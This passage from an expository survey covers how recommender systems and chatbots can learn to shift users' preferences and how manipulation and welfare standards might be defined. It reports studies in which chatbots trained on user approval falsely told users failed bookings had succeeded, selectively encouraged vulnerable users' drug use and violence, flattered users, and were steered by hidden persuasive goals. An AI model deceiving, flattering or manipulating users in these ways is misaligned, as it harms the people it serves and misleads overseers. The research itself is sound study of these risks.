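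The proof compares a one-off loss with a recurring gain. Reaching the point where the person changes takes a fixed number of rounds, so the algorithm loses at most a fixed amount of reward, C, compared with leaving the person alone. After that, it gets an average of g more per round. Influence therefore gives a higher total reward once there are more than about C/g later rounds. Because the process is finite, there is a horizon beyond which influence outperforms every policy that avoids it.

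Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the exposure stops, but the same arithmetic applies. The first exposure yields 110 less than doing nothing, and each later one yields 90 more, so two later rounds are enough to make up the loss. If the changed Bob valued conspiracy theories at 11 instead of 100, the gain would be only 1 per round, and exposure would outperform doing nothing only over horizons longer than 111 rounds. With discounting, γ would have to exceed 0.991.

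The theorem's condition is easy to meet, since the person only has to become slightly easier to please. But the theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon must be, and it applies to the best policy, which a real training method may never find. It is therefore a good reason to check systems with long horizons for influence on people, but only weak evidence that any particular system has learned to influence them.

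### When looking further ahead helps

By contrast, a longer planning horizon can lead an algorithm to avoid clickbait. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a misleading headline earns more than news at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that the algorithm earns 10 for showing news to a trusting user and 15 for showing clickbait, but only 4 for showing either after the first clickbait headline. An algorithm that considers one round shows clickbait and earns 15, then 4 in every later round. An algorithm that considers two rounds shows news, because news followed by clickbait earns 25 (10 + 15), while starting with clickbait earns 19 (15 + 4).

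That two-round plan still ends with clickbait. The user sees the clickbait if the interaction ends after two rounds. But if the algorithm makes a new two-round plan every round, it never reaches the clickbait step, and the user sees only news. A modeller who reports a horizon should therefore say whether it is the length of the interaction or how far ahead the algorithm plans.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, according to Carroll and colleagues. They warn that the same remedy can make slower kinds of influence profitable, such as addiction. Suppose the platform could also run a feed that builds a habit, worth 6 in each of the first three rounds and 14 in every round after that. The totals for keeping to one kind of content throughout are:

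| Horizon | News | Clickbait | Habit-building feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | 23 | 18 |
| 5 | 50 | 31 | 46 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 | 116 |

News is the best choice only for horizons of two to five rounds. Here the horizon limits which kinds of influence are possible, because an algorithm trained on three-round interactions never reaches the reward from the habit. It also determines whether influence is worthwhile. Five rounds are enough to form the habit, but not enough for its reward to make up for what was lost in forming it. Finally, the horizon determines whether the algorithm takes later losses into account, and doing so rules out clickbait.

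These effects can combine so that influence is best only for a middle range of horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructions, influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two rounds and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction gives 1 per round. Influence is best only for horizons of 6 to 15 rounds. Results from testing a system at one horizon are therefore weak evidence of how a version that plans over a different horizon will behave.

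### How far ahead a system really looks

A system's horizon can be longer than its design suggests. A recommender might predict, for each video, how long the user will keep watching over the whole session, and then pick the video with the highest prediction, without planning any later choices. But after each deployment, the platform retrains it on new sessions in which the updated recommender also chose the later videos. Each retraining estimates how well the current policy does over a session, and picking the video with the highest prediction then improves on that policy. This process is called policy iteration in reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues show that it converges to the policy that is best over the whole session if the predictions are accurate enough.

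The effective horizon is therefore the period the metric covers. Such a metric includes the platform's effect on later rounds, which retraining in the exposure example did not account for. Real platforms also filter and re-rank their recommendations, and their users change for other reasons, so actual systems may fall well short of this optimum.

The timing of the judgement matters too. Users rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. If Bob rates the conspiracy theories after they have converted him, the first exposure scores 100 instead of −100, and the algorithm benefits from influencing him even with a horizon of one round. Carroll and colleagues consider the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings close to this case, which would explain why it can encourage flattery without any planning.

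### Penalties on induced shifts

The obvious remedy is to penalise the algorithm for influencing users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated users. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users chose items according to their tastes, which then drifted towards tastes that the content they expected to see would satisfy more easily. Users were also more predictable in certain parts of the circle, which gave the recommender an incentive to move them there.

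The items each user chose were scored by the user's current tastes, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, which served as the inaction baseline. The penalised versions of the recommender maximised the sum of all three scores, and the unpenalised versions maximised only the score by current tastes.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
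|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored highest when judged by users' current, shifted tastes, but slightly below zero when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty made the score by initial tastes positive but reduced the score by current tastes by 30%. The myopic recommender also shifted users' tastes, though less, so a short horizon was only a partial remedy.

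The size of the penalty needed to prevent influence depends on how much reward the influence brings. If the algorithm adds Bob's initial judgement to his real-time reward with weight ν, each later exposure yields 100 − 100ν and each round of inaction yields 10 + 10ν. Inaction is better than conversion at every horizon only when ν is above 9/11, or about 0.82. With a smaller weight, conversion is still better over a long enough horizon, and the penalty only makes that horizon longer. Someone choosing ν from short trials could easily set it too low.

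A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how a new recommender would change them. A penalised recommender trained against this model scored 15.52 in total across the three measures, almost as much as the 16.05 achieved with direct access to the users. For the unpenalised recommender trained on it, the model predicted a total of 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the damage, which is a serious weakness if a platform uses it to decide whether a recommender is safe enough to deploy.

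These results show that the method can work when the incentive exists and the modeller knows how tastes produce choices. They don't measure how strong the incentive is on real platforms, because the researchers built it into the simulation. The penalty also applies to welcome changes in taste, such as when a user comes to love jazz through good recommendations.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes two limits instead of a penalty: a budget for the total change in a person's preferences and a cap on the change in any one step. In the news reader example, if nothing pulls the reader back to their initial opinion and content stays 0.1 ahead of them, their opinion moves by 0.02 per round. A cap of 0.05 per round never stops this, but a budget of 0.3 stops it after 15 rounds. With limits, the modeller doesn't have to estimate what influence is worth to the platform, but still needs a baseline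 and a way to measure preferences.

### Language models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for similar behaviour in chatbots. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, talk to users simulated by other language models. The users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the researchers trained the chatbot to earn more approval, and the cycle repeated. The conversations covered therapy-like support, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and politics.

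Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, since they couldn't see the error. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users open to manipulation. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

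Even a small minority of vulnerable users can be enough to reward harmful encouragement. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and such encouragement gains one point of approval from each of them and loses one from anyone else. Encouraging everyone changes average approval by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, but encouraging only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.02. The size of the minority affects how much the chatbot gains by targeting it, but not whether it gains. The chatbot's ability to tell users apart matters more. Even if it recognises every vulnerable user, targeting lowers average approval once it mistakes more than about one in 49 of the others for vulnerable. The experiment made the groups easy to tell apart by giving them distinct personalities, though the effect persisted when the descriptions no longer called the vulnerable users gullible. A deployed chatbot that remembers past conversations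 may also have good clues about who is vulnerable.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change in the model's behaviour, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they showed no difference from the original model.

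The main limitation is that the users were simulated. The researchers instructed them to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. It gives good evidence that ordinary training can produce models that find and exploit such users if they exist. The harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't test the horizon theorem, because conversations lasted only one or two rounds. Attempts with up to ten rounds were too unstable to produce clearly worse behaviour.

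### Deployed chatbots trained on approval

Companies have since published results from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. They built a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart and added its prediction to the chatbot's reward, alongside helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). They then tested three versions on at least a million prompts each.

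| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes did so in reply after reply while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. As in the clickbait example, the reward covers a single message and leaves out the harm of ending a conversation early. Before training, Han and colleagues had found that users who gave more hearts were more likely to return in their second week, but this correlation did not guarantee that training a chatbot to collect hearts would bring people back.

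Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where changes in a person's beliefs or habits would matter a great deal. But the test counted reactions to messages, so it shows how approval changes a chatbot but not how the chatbot then changes people. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts provide a little evidence about the latter, since a single conversation with a chatbot that endorsed them made people surer that they were right.

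OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows how such a change can pass a company's checks. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Small trials suggested that users liked the new version, but a trial that measures approval can't detect that a model is winning too much of it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the trial results.

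The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory, and didn't isolate their effects. Sycophancy can also have other origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Ethan Perez and colleagues that found sycophancy in models before any training on human feedback, and a later test that failed to reproduce the result on OpenAI's models. A chatbot's sycophancy is therefore consistent with an influence incentive but doesn't prove there was one.

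In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This change is the remedy for clickbait, and it should help with flattery that users later resent. It would not help with flattery that makes users permanently easier to please, and the horizon theorem suggests it could make that kind more rewarding for the algorithm.

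Meta has also optimised chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. Predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes helped to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released to the public beat the baseline in week-long trials, by up to 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth.

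No single reward in this process depends on anything after a user's next reply. But Meta judged each release by a week of use and used the resulting conversations in the next round of training, so the effective horizon may be closer to a week than to ten minutes. The engagement figures can't show whether the gains came from better conversation or from users growing more attached to the characters. To separate the two, Meta could move some long-term users back to an older version and compare their engagement with that of new users on the same version. If the long-term users still talked more, attachment would be one explanation, although people who stay for months may have been keener from the start.

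## Telling manipulation from other influence

An interaction model can show that an algorithm changed someone, but good teachers change people too, so change alone isn't enough to establish manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sorted proposed definitions by four criteria: an incentive to influence the person, intent, covertness and harm. They found no agreed definition and no reliable way to measure manipulation. Philosophers have also suggested that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, or that a manipulator is indifferent to whether the person has good grounds for the change.

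### Seven tests and five cases

With the inaction baseline, that makes seven tests. Covertness and bypassing reason have no standard formula, so those rows give one possible version.

| Test | Influence is suspect if |
|---|---|
| Departure from inaction | The person's state x follows a different course, in probability, from the one it would follow under inaction |
| Incentive | A causal path runs from the algorithm's action through x to its reward |
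| Intent | The algorithm had alternatives, foresaw the effect on x and gained from it |
| Covertness | The person is wrong about the policy π, and knowing it would change their response |
| Harm | The person ends up worse off than under inaction |
| Bypassing reason | The person's new state differs from the one they would have reached by reasoning from what they saw |
| Indifference | The aim of giving the person good grounds does not explain the choice of action |

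Five cases show how the tests differ:

- A tutor plans a series of maths exercises for a student who asked for help. Its reward is the student's later marks.
- An advertiser gives true, relevant reasons to buy a pair of shoes, in a clearly labelled advertisement. It uses these reasons because they sell, and the shoes suit the buyer.
- A chatbot trained on users' ratings praises a weak business plan, and the user invests in it.
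- A recommender shows whichever headline has the highest predicted click rate. It has learned to pick clickbait without planning anything, and readers come to trust it less.
- A player faces an opponent who follows the leader, in the game with rows Up and Down. The player chooses Up for 500 rounds, then switches to Down and wins 900 points.

| Test | Tutor | Advertiser | Chatbot | Recommender | Player |
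|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Covertness | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Harm | No | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the baseline |
| Bypassing reason | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Indifference | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What doing nothing means

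All five cases depart from inaction, so a departure can't be enough for manipulation. It isn't strictly necessary either, because an attempt to manipulate someone can fail, as when a fraudster's target sees through the story.

The baseline is also hard to define for a deployed feed. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list random recommendations, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all as possible baselines. The choice can reverse the result. The feed that matched a news reader's opinion of 0.5 left it higher than random articles would have, but lower than a rival feed with only favourable articles, which would have raised it to 0.75. Compared with no platform, the feed had no effect if the opinion would not have changed otherwise.

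In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because a site ranking by upvotes would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary but still find the inaction baseline useful for theory. They recommend extra caution where it is especially hard to say what inaction would be.

Even a well-defined baseline shows only what the algorithm caused. The way a person would have developed without the algorithm isn't automatically the right standard, because friends, advertisers and other platforms shape that development too, and it can go badly. Without the algorithm, someone might drift into a conspiracy theory or never learn algebra. A feed that kept that person out of the conspiracy theory would depart from the baseline just as much as one that drew someone else in.

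### Incentives and intentions

The incentive test has a similar problem with the tutor, which needs an incentive to change what the student knows in order to be useful. An incentive also doesn't always lead to manipulation, since the system may never learn the behaviour that the incentive rewards. And manipulation can occur without an incentive, for instance when a language model imitates manipulative dialogue from novels. Incentives are still worth checking, because Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect them to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

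The result also depends on which part of x the modeller looks at. Clickbait earns clicks by arousing curiosity, so the recommender has an incentive to arouse it. It has no incentive to reduce trust, because that loss comes after the click it counts. Yet the loss of trust is a large part of why clickbait is objectionable.

Intent is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. One way to test for it is to change how an action affects the person and see whether the system adapts. The player would adapt, because Down always gives it at least as high a payoff as Up against an opponent who has stopped learning, and the 500 rounds of Up make sense only as a way to mislead. The recommender would not adapt if its effect on trust changed, because it picks whatever gets the most clicks now, whether or not trust falls afterwards.

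But if readers stopped clicking on clickbait, the platform's next retraining would shift the recommender to something else. So the system adapts to readers' curiosity only if retraining counts as part of the system.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that requiring intent excludes too much. For example, some website software tries several designs and automatically adopts the one that sells most, and that design may trick customers although nobody intended it to. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that without the intent requirement, a system that did something covert and harmful once, while exploring at random, would count as manipulative.

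*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead at the designer's intention or at whether the harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability seems the better standard for holding a company responsible, since the company can see its own click data. The system's own intent matters more for predicting what it will do when conditions change.

### Hidden influence and bypassed reason

Covertness fits the chatbot and the player well, since neither would have the same effect on someone who knew the policy. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't.

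Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use them as an example of manipulation that needn't be. Klenk adds subscriptions made deliberately tiring to cancel, whose victims often know what is happening. Neither is clearly coercion, because the person can still refuse or cancel. Klenk also worries that defining manipulation as hidden puts the burden on victims to uncover it.

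If manipulation requires hiding something, that could be the system's goal, the psychological mechanism it uses, or the fact that it is choosing at all. A student may know that a tutoring program is meant to teach them but not how it picks exercises. Most people would not call that manipulation, so hiding the goal probably matters more than hiding the method.

If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, clickbait counts as manipulation because it works through curiosity. But the tutor's influence also partly counts, because drill builds habits without argument. Klenk notes that people often accept what a credible source tells them without deliberating, and that this is usually harmless.

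The test also misses people who reason well from a false premise, like the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' sycophancy model, because nothing bypasses their reason. One could count the gap between this user's belief and an informed user's as manipulation, but the test would then measure what the user doesn't know about the chatbot, making it a test of covertness again.

### Harm

To test for harm, the modeller needs a measure of how well off the person is and a baseline to compare it with. The person playing against the algorithm earns 0 points in total. This is no worse than not playing, but they would have earned 100 against an algorithm that always played Up and about 1,000 against one that always played Down.

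Manipulation can also be good for people. Klenk imagines a health assistant that tells a user to be ashamed of the meal they ordered. The remark may lead the user to eat better, but many people would still call it manipulative.

Laws against manipulation tend to require harm because this limits what they prohibit. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, note that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Such a rule can miss harm that builds up slowly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of scrolling, where a single session may only keep someone from doing the laundry, but the habit can take up years. Twenty unwanted minutes a day add up to about 120 hours a year, but a regulator who judged each session separately would never find significant harm.

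### Indifference to good grounds

Klenk proposes that influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and its method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. This definition covers the recommender without attributing intentions to it, and it covers open pressure as well as hidden tricks.

Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system did with what it would have done if it had aimed to reveal reasons. Suppose the chatbot can praise the business plan, for an expected rating of 9 out of 10, or explain the plan's main flaw, for an expected rating of 6. A chatbot that maximises ratings praises the plan, whereas one that aims to inform explains the flaw. The discrepancy is evidence of indifference.

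The comparison works only when the two aims lead to different actions. If users came to prefer candour and rated the explanation 10, both chatbots would explain the flaw, although ratings would still determine what the first one did. Similarly, the honest advertiser gives good reasons because they sell, so it is manipulative by Klenk's definition but passes his comparison. The same may be true of the tutor if it is rewarded for higher marks however the student achieves them. Klenk acknowledges the risk that his definition might classify all generative AI as manipulative. For an auditor, the comparison is more useful than the definition, provided the audit includes situations where candour would lower the system's reward.

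One could also combine the tests. Counting any influence that meets at least one test as manipulation is cautious, but it includes the tutor. Requiring an incentive, covertness and harm excludes the tutor and the advertiser and keeps the chatbot. Requiring intent too would exclude the recommender. Whether learned clickbait is manipulation therefore depends largely on whether manipulation needs intent.

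### One set of equations, two stories

Carroll and colleagues show that it is difficult to calculate whether influence is legitimate from the decision process itself. They retell the story of Bob and the conspiracy theories with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. A nudge energises her, and she becomes tired again if the trainer does nothing.

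| Value to the person | Do nothing | Intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state; Diana tired | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist; Diana energised | −100 | 100 |

The two decision processes are identical apart from the names. Any rule that uses only the states, actions, probabilities and rewards must therefore give the same answer for both. Someone who thinks the algorithm should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana can't get both answers from such a rule.

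The argument assumes that the two cases deserve different answers. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging Diana against her wishes may be paternalistic, and someone who would leave both people alone can apply one rule to both cases. But one convincing pair is enough for the argument, and others are easy to find. For example, the same numbers can describe a child who hates the piano until they play well and an adult who dislikes gambling until they are hooked.

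One objection is that the processes look identical only because the model leaves out whatever distinguishes Bob from Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete specification, but they answer that the missing information is very hard to collect and that preference-learning methods could plausibly return the same numbers for both people. These are practical difficulties, so the argument shows that preferences and their dynamics are not enough to determine legitimacy, but it does not show that a richer model would fail.

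### Adding reasons, knowledge and consent

Asking whether the person approves of the change doesn't separate the two cases, because Bob and Diana both object beforehand and approve afterwards. But their histories may differ. Diana might have signed up for the trainer when she was rested, knowing she would resist it later, whereas Bob never asked for conspiracy theories.

A modeller could add three entries to x: whether the person asked for this kind of influence, whether they knew how the system worked, and whether they would keep their new view after learning why the system had shown them the material. A rule that requires all three would allow the trainer to nudge Diana and stop the recommender from converting Bob. It would also allow the tutor, if the student knows roughly how the tutor works. Consent might even excuse the player, since people who play a bluffing game accept that others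 will mislead them.

These entries are part of the person's state, so the algorithm can change them too. Once converted, Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories, so a request should count only if it came before the influence. Klenk points out that a system might even change users' views about what counts as manipulation. A weaker form of the relabelling argument also applies, because the same entry for consent could represent a considered request or a box that someone ticked to get rid of a pop-up.

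The equations can't distinguish these, but an investigator often can. People who disagree about Diana can check what she signed and what she knew at the time, so the richer model at least makes part of a moral disagreement factual. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people, for example, how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. They warn that a platform has a conflict of interest when users want to spend less time on it.

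### Measuring manipulation in people

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the language model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. They measured separately how often the model used manipulative methods and how much people changed.

Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance on a policy or how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read one-sided flip cards. The others chatted for at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In half of these chats, its instructions were to use particular manipulative cues, while in the rest it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could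 act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

The researchers used a second language model to search the policy chats for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the first model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when the first model had only the goal.

| Domain | Chat compared with flip cards | Cue instructions compared with goal only |
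|---|---|---|
| Policy | Larger effect on three of four measures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Larger effect on three of four measures | More people strengthened their view; no other significant difference |
| Health | Mixed | More people changed sides |

In the policy studies, more than three times as many replies contained manipulative cues, but the effect did not differ significantly. People changed less in chats with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in chats where the model maligned a group or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations are weak evidence about cause because the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

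Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country does not reliably predict results in another.

A smaller experiment also found little connection between manipulative language and belief change. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden goal, either harmful or benign. They applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations. Nearly all the methods' scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. A general rating of persuasiveness had a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.14.

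Language models that predicted the change directly reached much higher correlations, from 0.38 to 0.46, but GPT-4o's predictions were off by about 14 points. Predicting no change for everyone would have done almost as well, because beliefs moved by about 16 points on average.

A manipulation detector may work correctly even if its scores don't predict belief change. If manipulation is defined by method, a failed guilt trip is still manipulation, while good arguments aren't, even if they change someone's beliefs a great deal. A safety test that counts only manipulative cues will miss effective influence that doesn't use them, and one that measures only belief change can't distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

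Neither experiment isolated the effect of hiding the goal, because nobody who chatted with a goal-directed model knew its goal at the time. Researchers could tell a random half of participants the model's goal and compare how much the model influenced each half. The difference would measure how much of the influence depended on concealment.

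## Choosing a welfare standard when preferences change

A woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this case to show that an assistant can face a hard choice between obeying an earlier request and a later one, even if it has not manipulated anyone. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health until she eats fast food without guilt. Ranking these options requires a welfare standard, meaning a rule for which of a person's preferences count when they differ before, during and after the interaction.

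### Normative ambiguity

The choice of standard matters less if a single policy is best by every preference the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call a decision process normatively ambiguous if no such policy exists. Formally, the process is ambiguous if no single policy maximises

E[Σ R_x(s(t), a(t), s(t+1))]

for every state x that some policy could bring about. The state x stays fixed throughout the sum, so each possible version of the person judges the whole course of events.

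The case of Diana and her AI trainer is ambiguous. The trainer should never nudge her to exercise according to her preferences when tired, but always nudge her according to her preferences when energised. Ambiguity tends to increase with the number of states an algorithm can bring about, because each new state adds a set of preferences that the best policy would have to satisfy.

A person's preferences can change without making it ambiguous what they want the algorithm to do. For example, an intervention might raise a man's ratings even though he would rather the algorithm did nothing, under both his original and his changed preferences. Carroll and colleagues would respect that consistent preference, though they acknowledge that someone could argue for intervening because his ratings would be higher.

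### Eight standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for ambiguous cases. Let r(x, t) be the value that a person in state x gives to what happens in round t. The interaction has H rounds, x(0) is the person's initial state, and x(H) is their state after the last round.

| Standard | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Real-time | Maximises E[Σ r(x(t), t)], where each round's judge is the person as they are then |
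| Final | Maximises E[Σ r(x(H), t)], where the person at the end judges everything |
| Initial | Maximises E[Σ r(x(0), t)], where the person at the start judges everything |
| Natural drift | Maximises E[Σ r(x′(t), t)], where x′(t) is the state the person would have been in under inaction |
| Influence-constrained | Maximises E[Σ r(x(t), t)] among policies that leave the person's course as it would be under inaction |
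| Myopic | Maximises E[r(x(t), t)] in each round, ignoring later rounds |
| Privileged | Maximises E[Σ r(x*, t)] for one state x* that the modeller considers authoritative |
| Unambiguously desirable | Gives every possible x at least as high a total E[Σ r(x, t)] as inaction does, and leaves no way to raise one of these totals without lowering another |

The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Carroll and colleagues show a problem with this in a cooking game where a robot helps a human player. Each dish needs three onions and one delivery and is worth 25 points. The player gets up to one extra point each time they do a task they enjoy, so a dish is worth 26 to someone who enjoys only deliveries and 28 to someone who enjoys only handling onions. Players come to enjoy whatever they do, so the robot can gain by blocking the plates until a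 player who loved deliveries takes up onions.

One argument for final reward is that people often understand their choices better afterwards. But the standard gives no weight to earlier objections, so it allows an algorithm to do anything the person will approve of by the end, and the assistant that soothes away health worries scores well.

Initial reward can give a system a reason to stop a person's preferences from changing, even though ignoring later preferences seems to remove the incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In the cooking game, the robot has a reason to stop the player from ever trying onions, even when using one would raise the score, because delivering a single onion would make the player half as keen on deliveries and they would then make fewer. A therapy chatbot could lock in a user who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought by encouraging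 these patterns when the user would otherwise have begun to question them. Asking the user again every month may not help, because someone who is locked in may repeat the same preference.

Natural drift allows for the ways people change on their own, but it ignores better preferences the algorithm could help them reach. Influence-constrained reward rules out all influence, so a tutor couldn't teach anything the student wouldn't have learned anyway. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy this standard allows is to do nothing. A myopic algorithm gains nothing from the person's future changes, but it may still choose clickbait, and it never accepts a small loss now for a large gain later.

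A privileged standard works well if the modeller picks the right judge. One candidate is the person as they would be with full information and no biases, an idea that the philosopher Roderick Firth developed for moral judgement in general. Firth's ideal observer is omniscient, so researchers can't collect ratings from it. They could try to infer its preferences by correcting real people's choices for bias, but Carroll and colleagues cite proofs that it is impossible in general to separate a person's biases from their preferences using behaviour alone.

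The unambiguously desirable standard works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor now, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would all prefer either career to staying undecided, so the algorithm may encourage either one. The standard compares each self's rating of a career only with the same self's rating of inaction, so nobody has to compare the cook's ratings with the teacher's.

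### Parfit's poet

Maximizing initial reward can also create an incentive to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Doing so would serve his initial preferences, even though he will hate life as a poet once he is living it.

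Suppose ambitious Derek values each round of poetry at 10 and any other round at 0, while Derek the poet values each round of poetry at −10. Ten rounds of encouragement are worth 100 by his initial preferences. By his preferences in each round, they are worth 10 for the first and −10 for each of the other nine, which totals −80. An assistant that follows his initial preferences therefore keeps him in a life he now dislikes.

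A privileged standard that picks the ambitious Derek fails in the same way, and so does natural drift, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant. Under final reward, the best policy encourages him in every round except the last, when it lets his ambition return so that he approves of the nine rounds of poetry. Under real-time reward, which did badly in the cooking game, the best policy leaves Derek alone.

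### One plan under every standard

The table shows the scores for a plan in which Diana's trainer nudges her in all three rounds. She starts tired and is energised after the first nudge. As before, when she is tired, inaction is worth 10 to her and a nudge −100; when she is energised, inaction is worth −100 and a nudge 100.

| Standard | Nudge three times | Do nothing | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
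| Real-time | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Nudge |
| Final | 300 | 30 | Nudge |
| Initial | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| Natural drift | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| Influence-constrained | Not allowed | 30 | Do nothing |
| Myopic, first round | −100 | 10 | Do nothing |
| Privileged, energised Diana | 300 | −300 | Nudge |
| Unambiguously desirable | −300 if tired, 300 if energised | 30 if tired, −300 if energised | Do nothing |

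The same three nudges score anywhere from −300 to 300, depending on the welfare standard. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that a policy "improves welfare by the user's own preferences" unless the modeller names the standard.

### Why unanimity can leave only inaction

Under the unambiguously desirable standard, a policy fails if even one possible version of the person would prefer doing nothing. By tired Diana's preferences, a three-round plan with n nudges is worth 30 − 110n, so even a single nudge is worse than doing nothing. Energised Diana would accept many plans with nudges, but they still fail. In general, if doing nothing is the uniquely best policy for even one possible version of the person, no other policy passes.

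Versions of the person who may never exist also have a veto. If a tutor could make a student despise mathematics, the preferences of that version of the student count against the tutor, even if the tutor would never do so. A more capable algorithm could bring about more such versions, so it faces a stricter test. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

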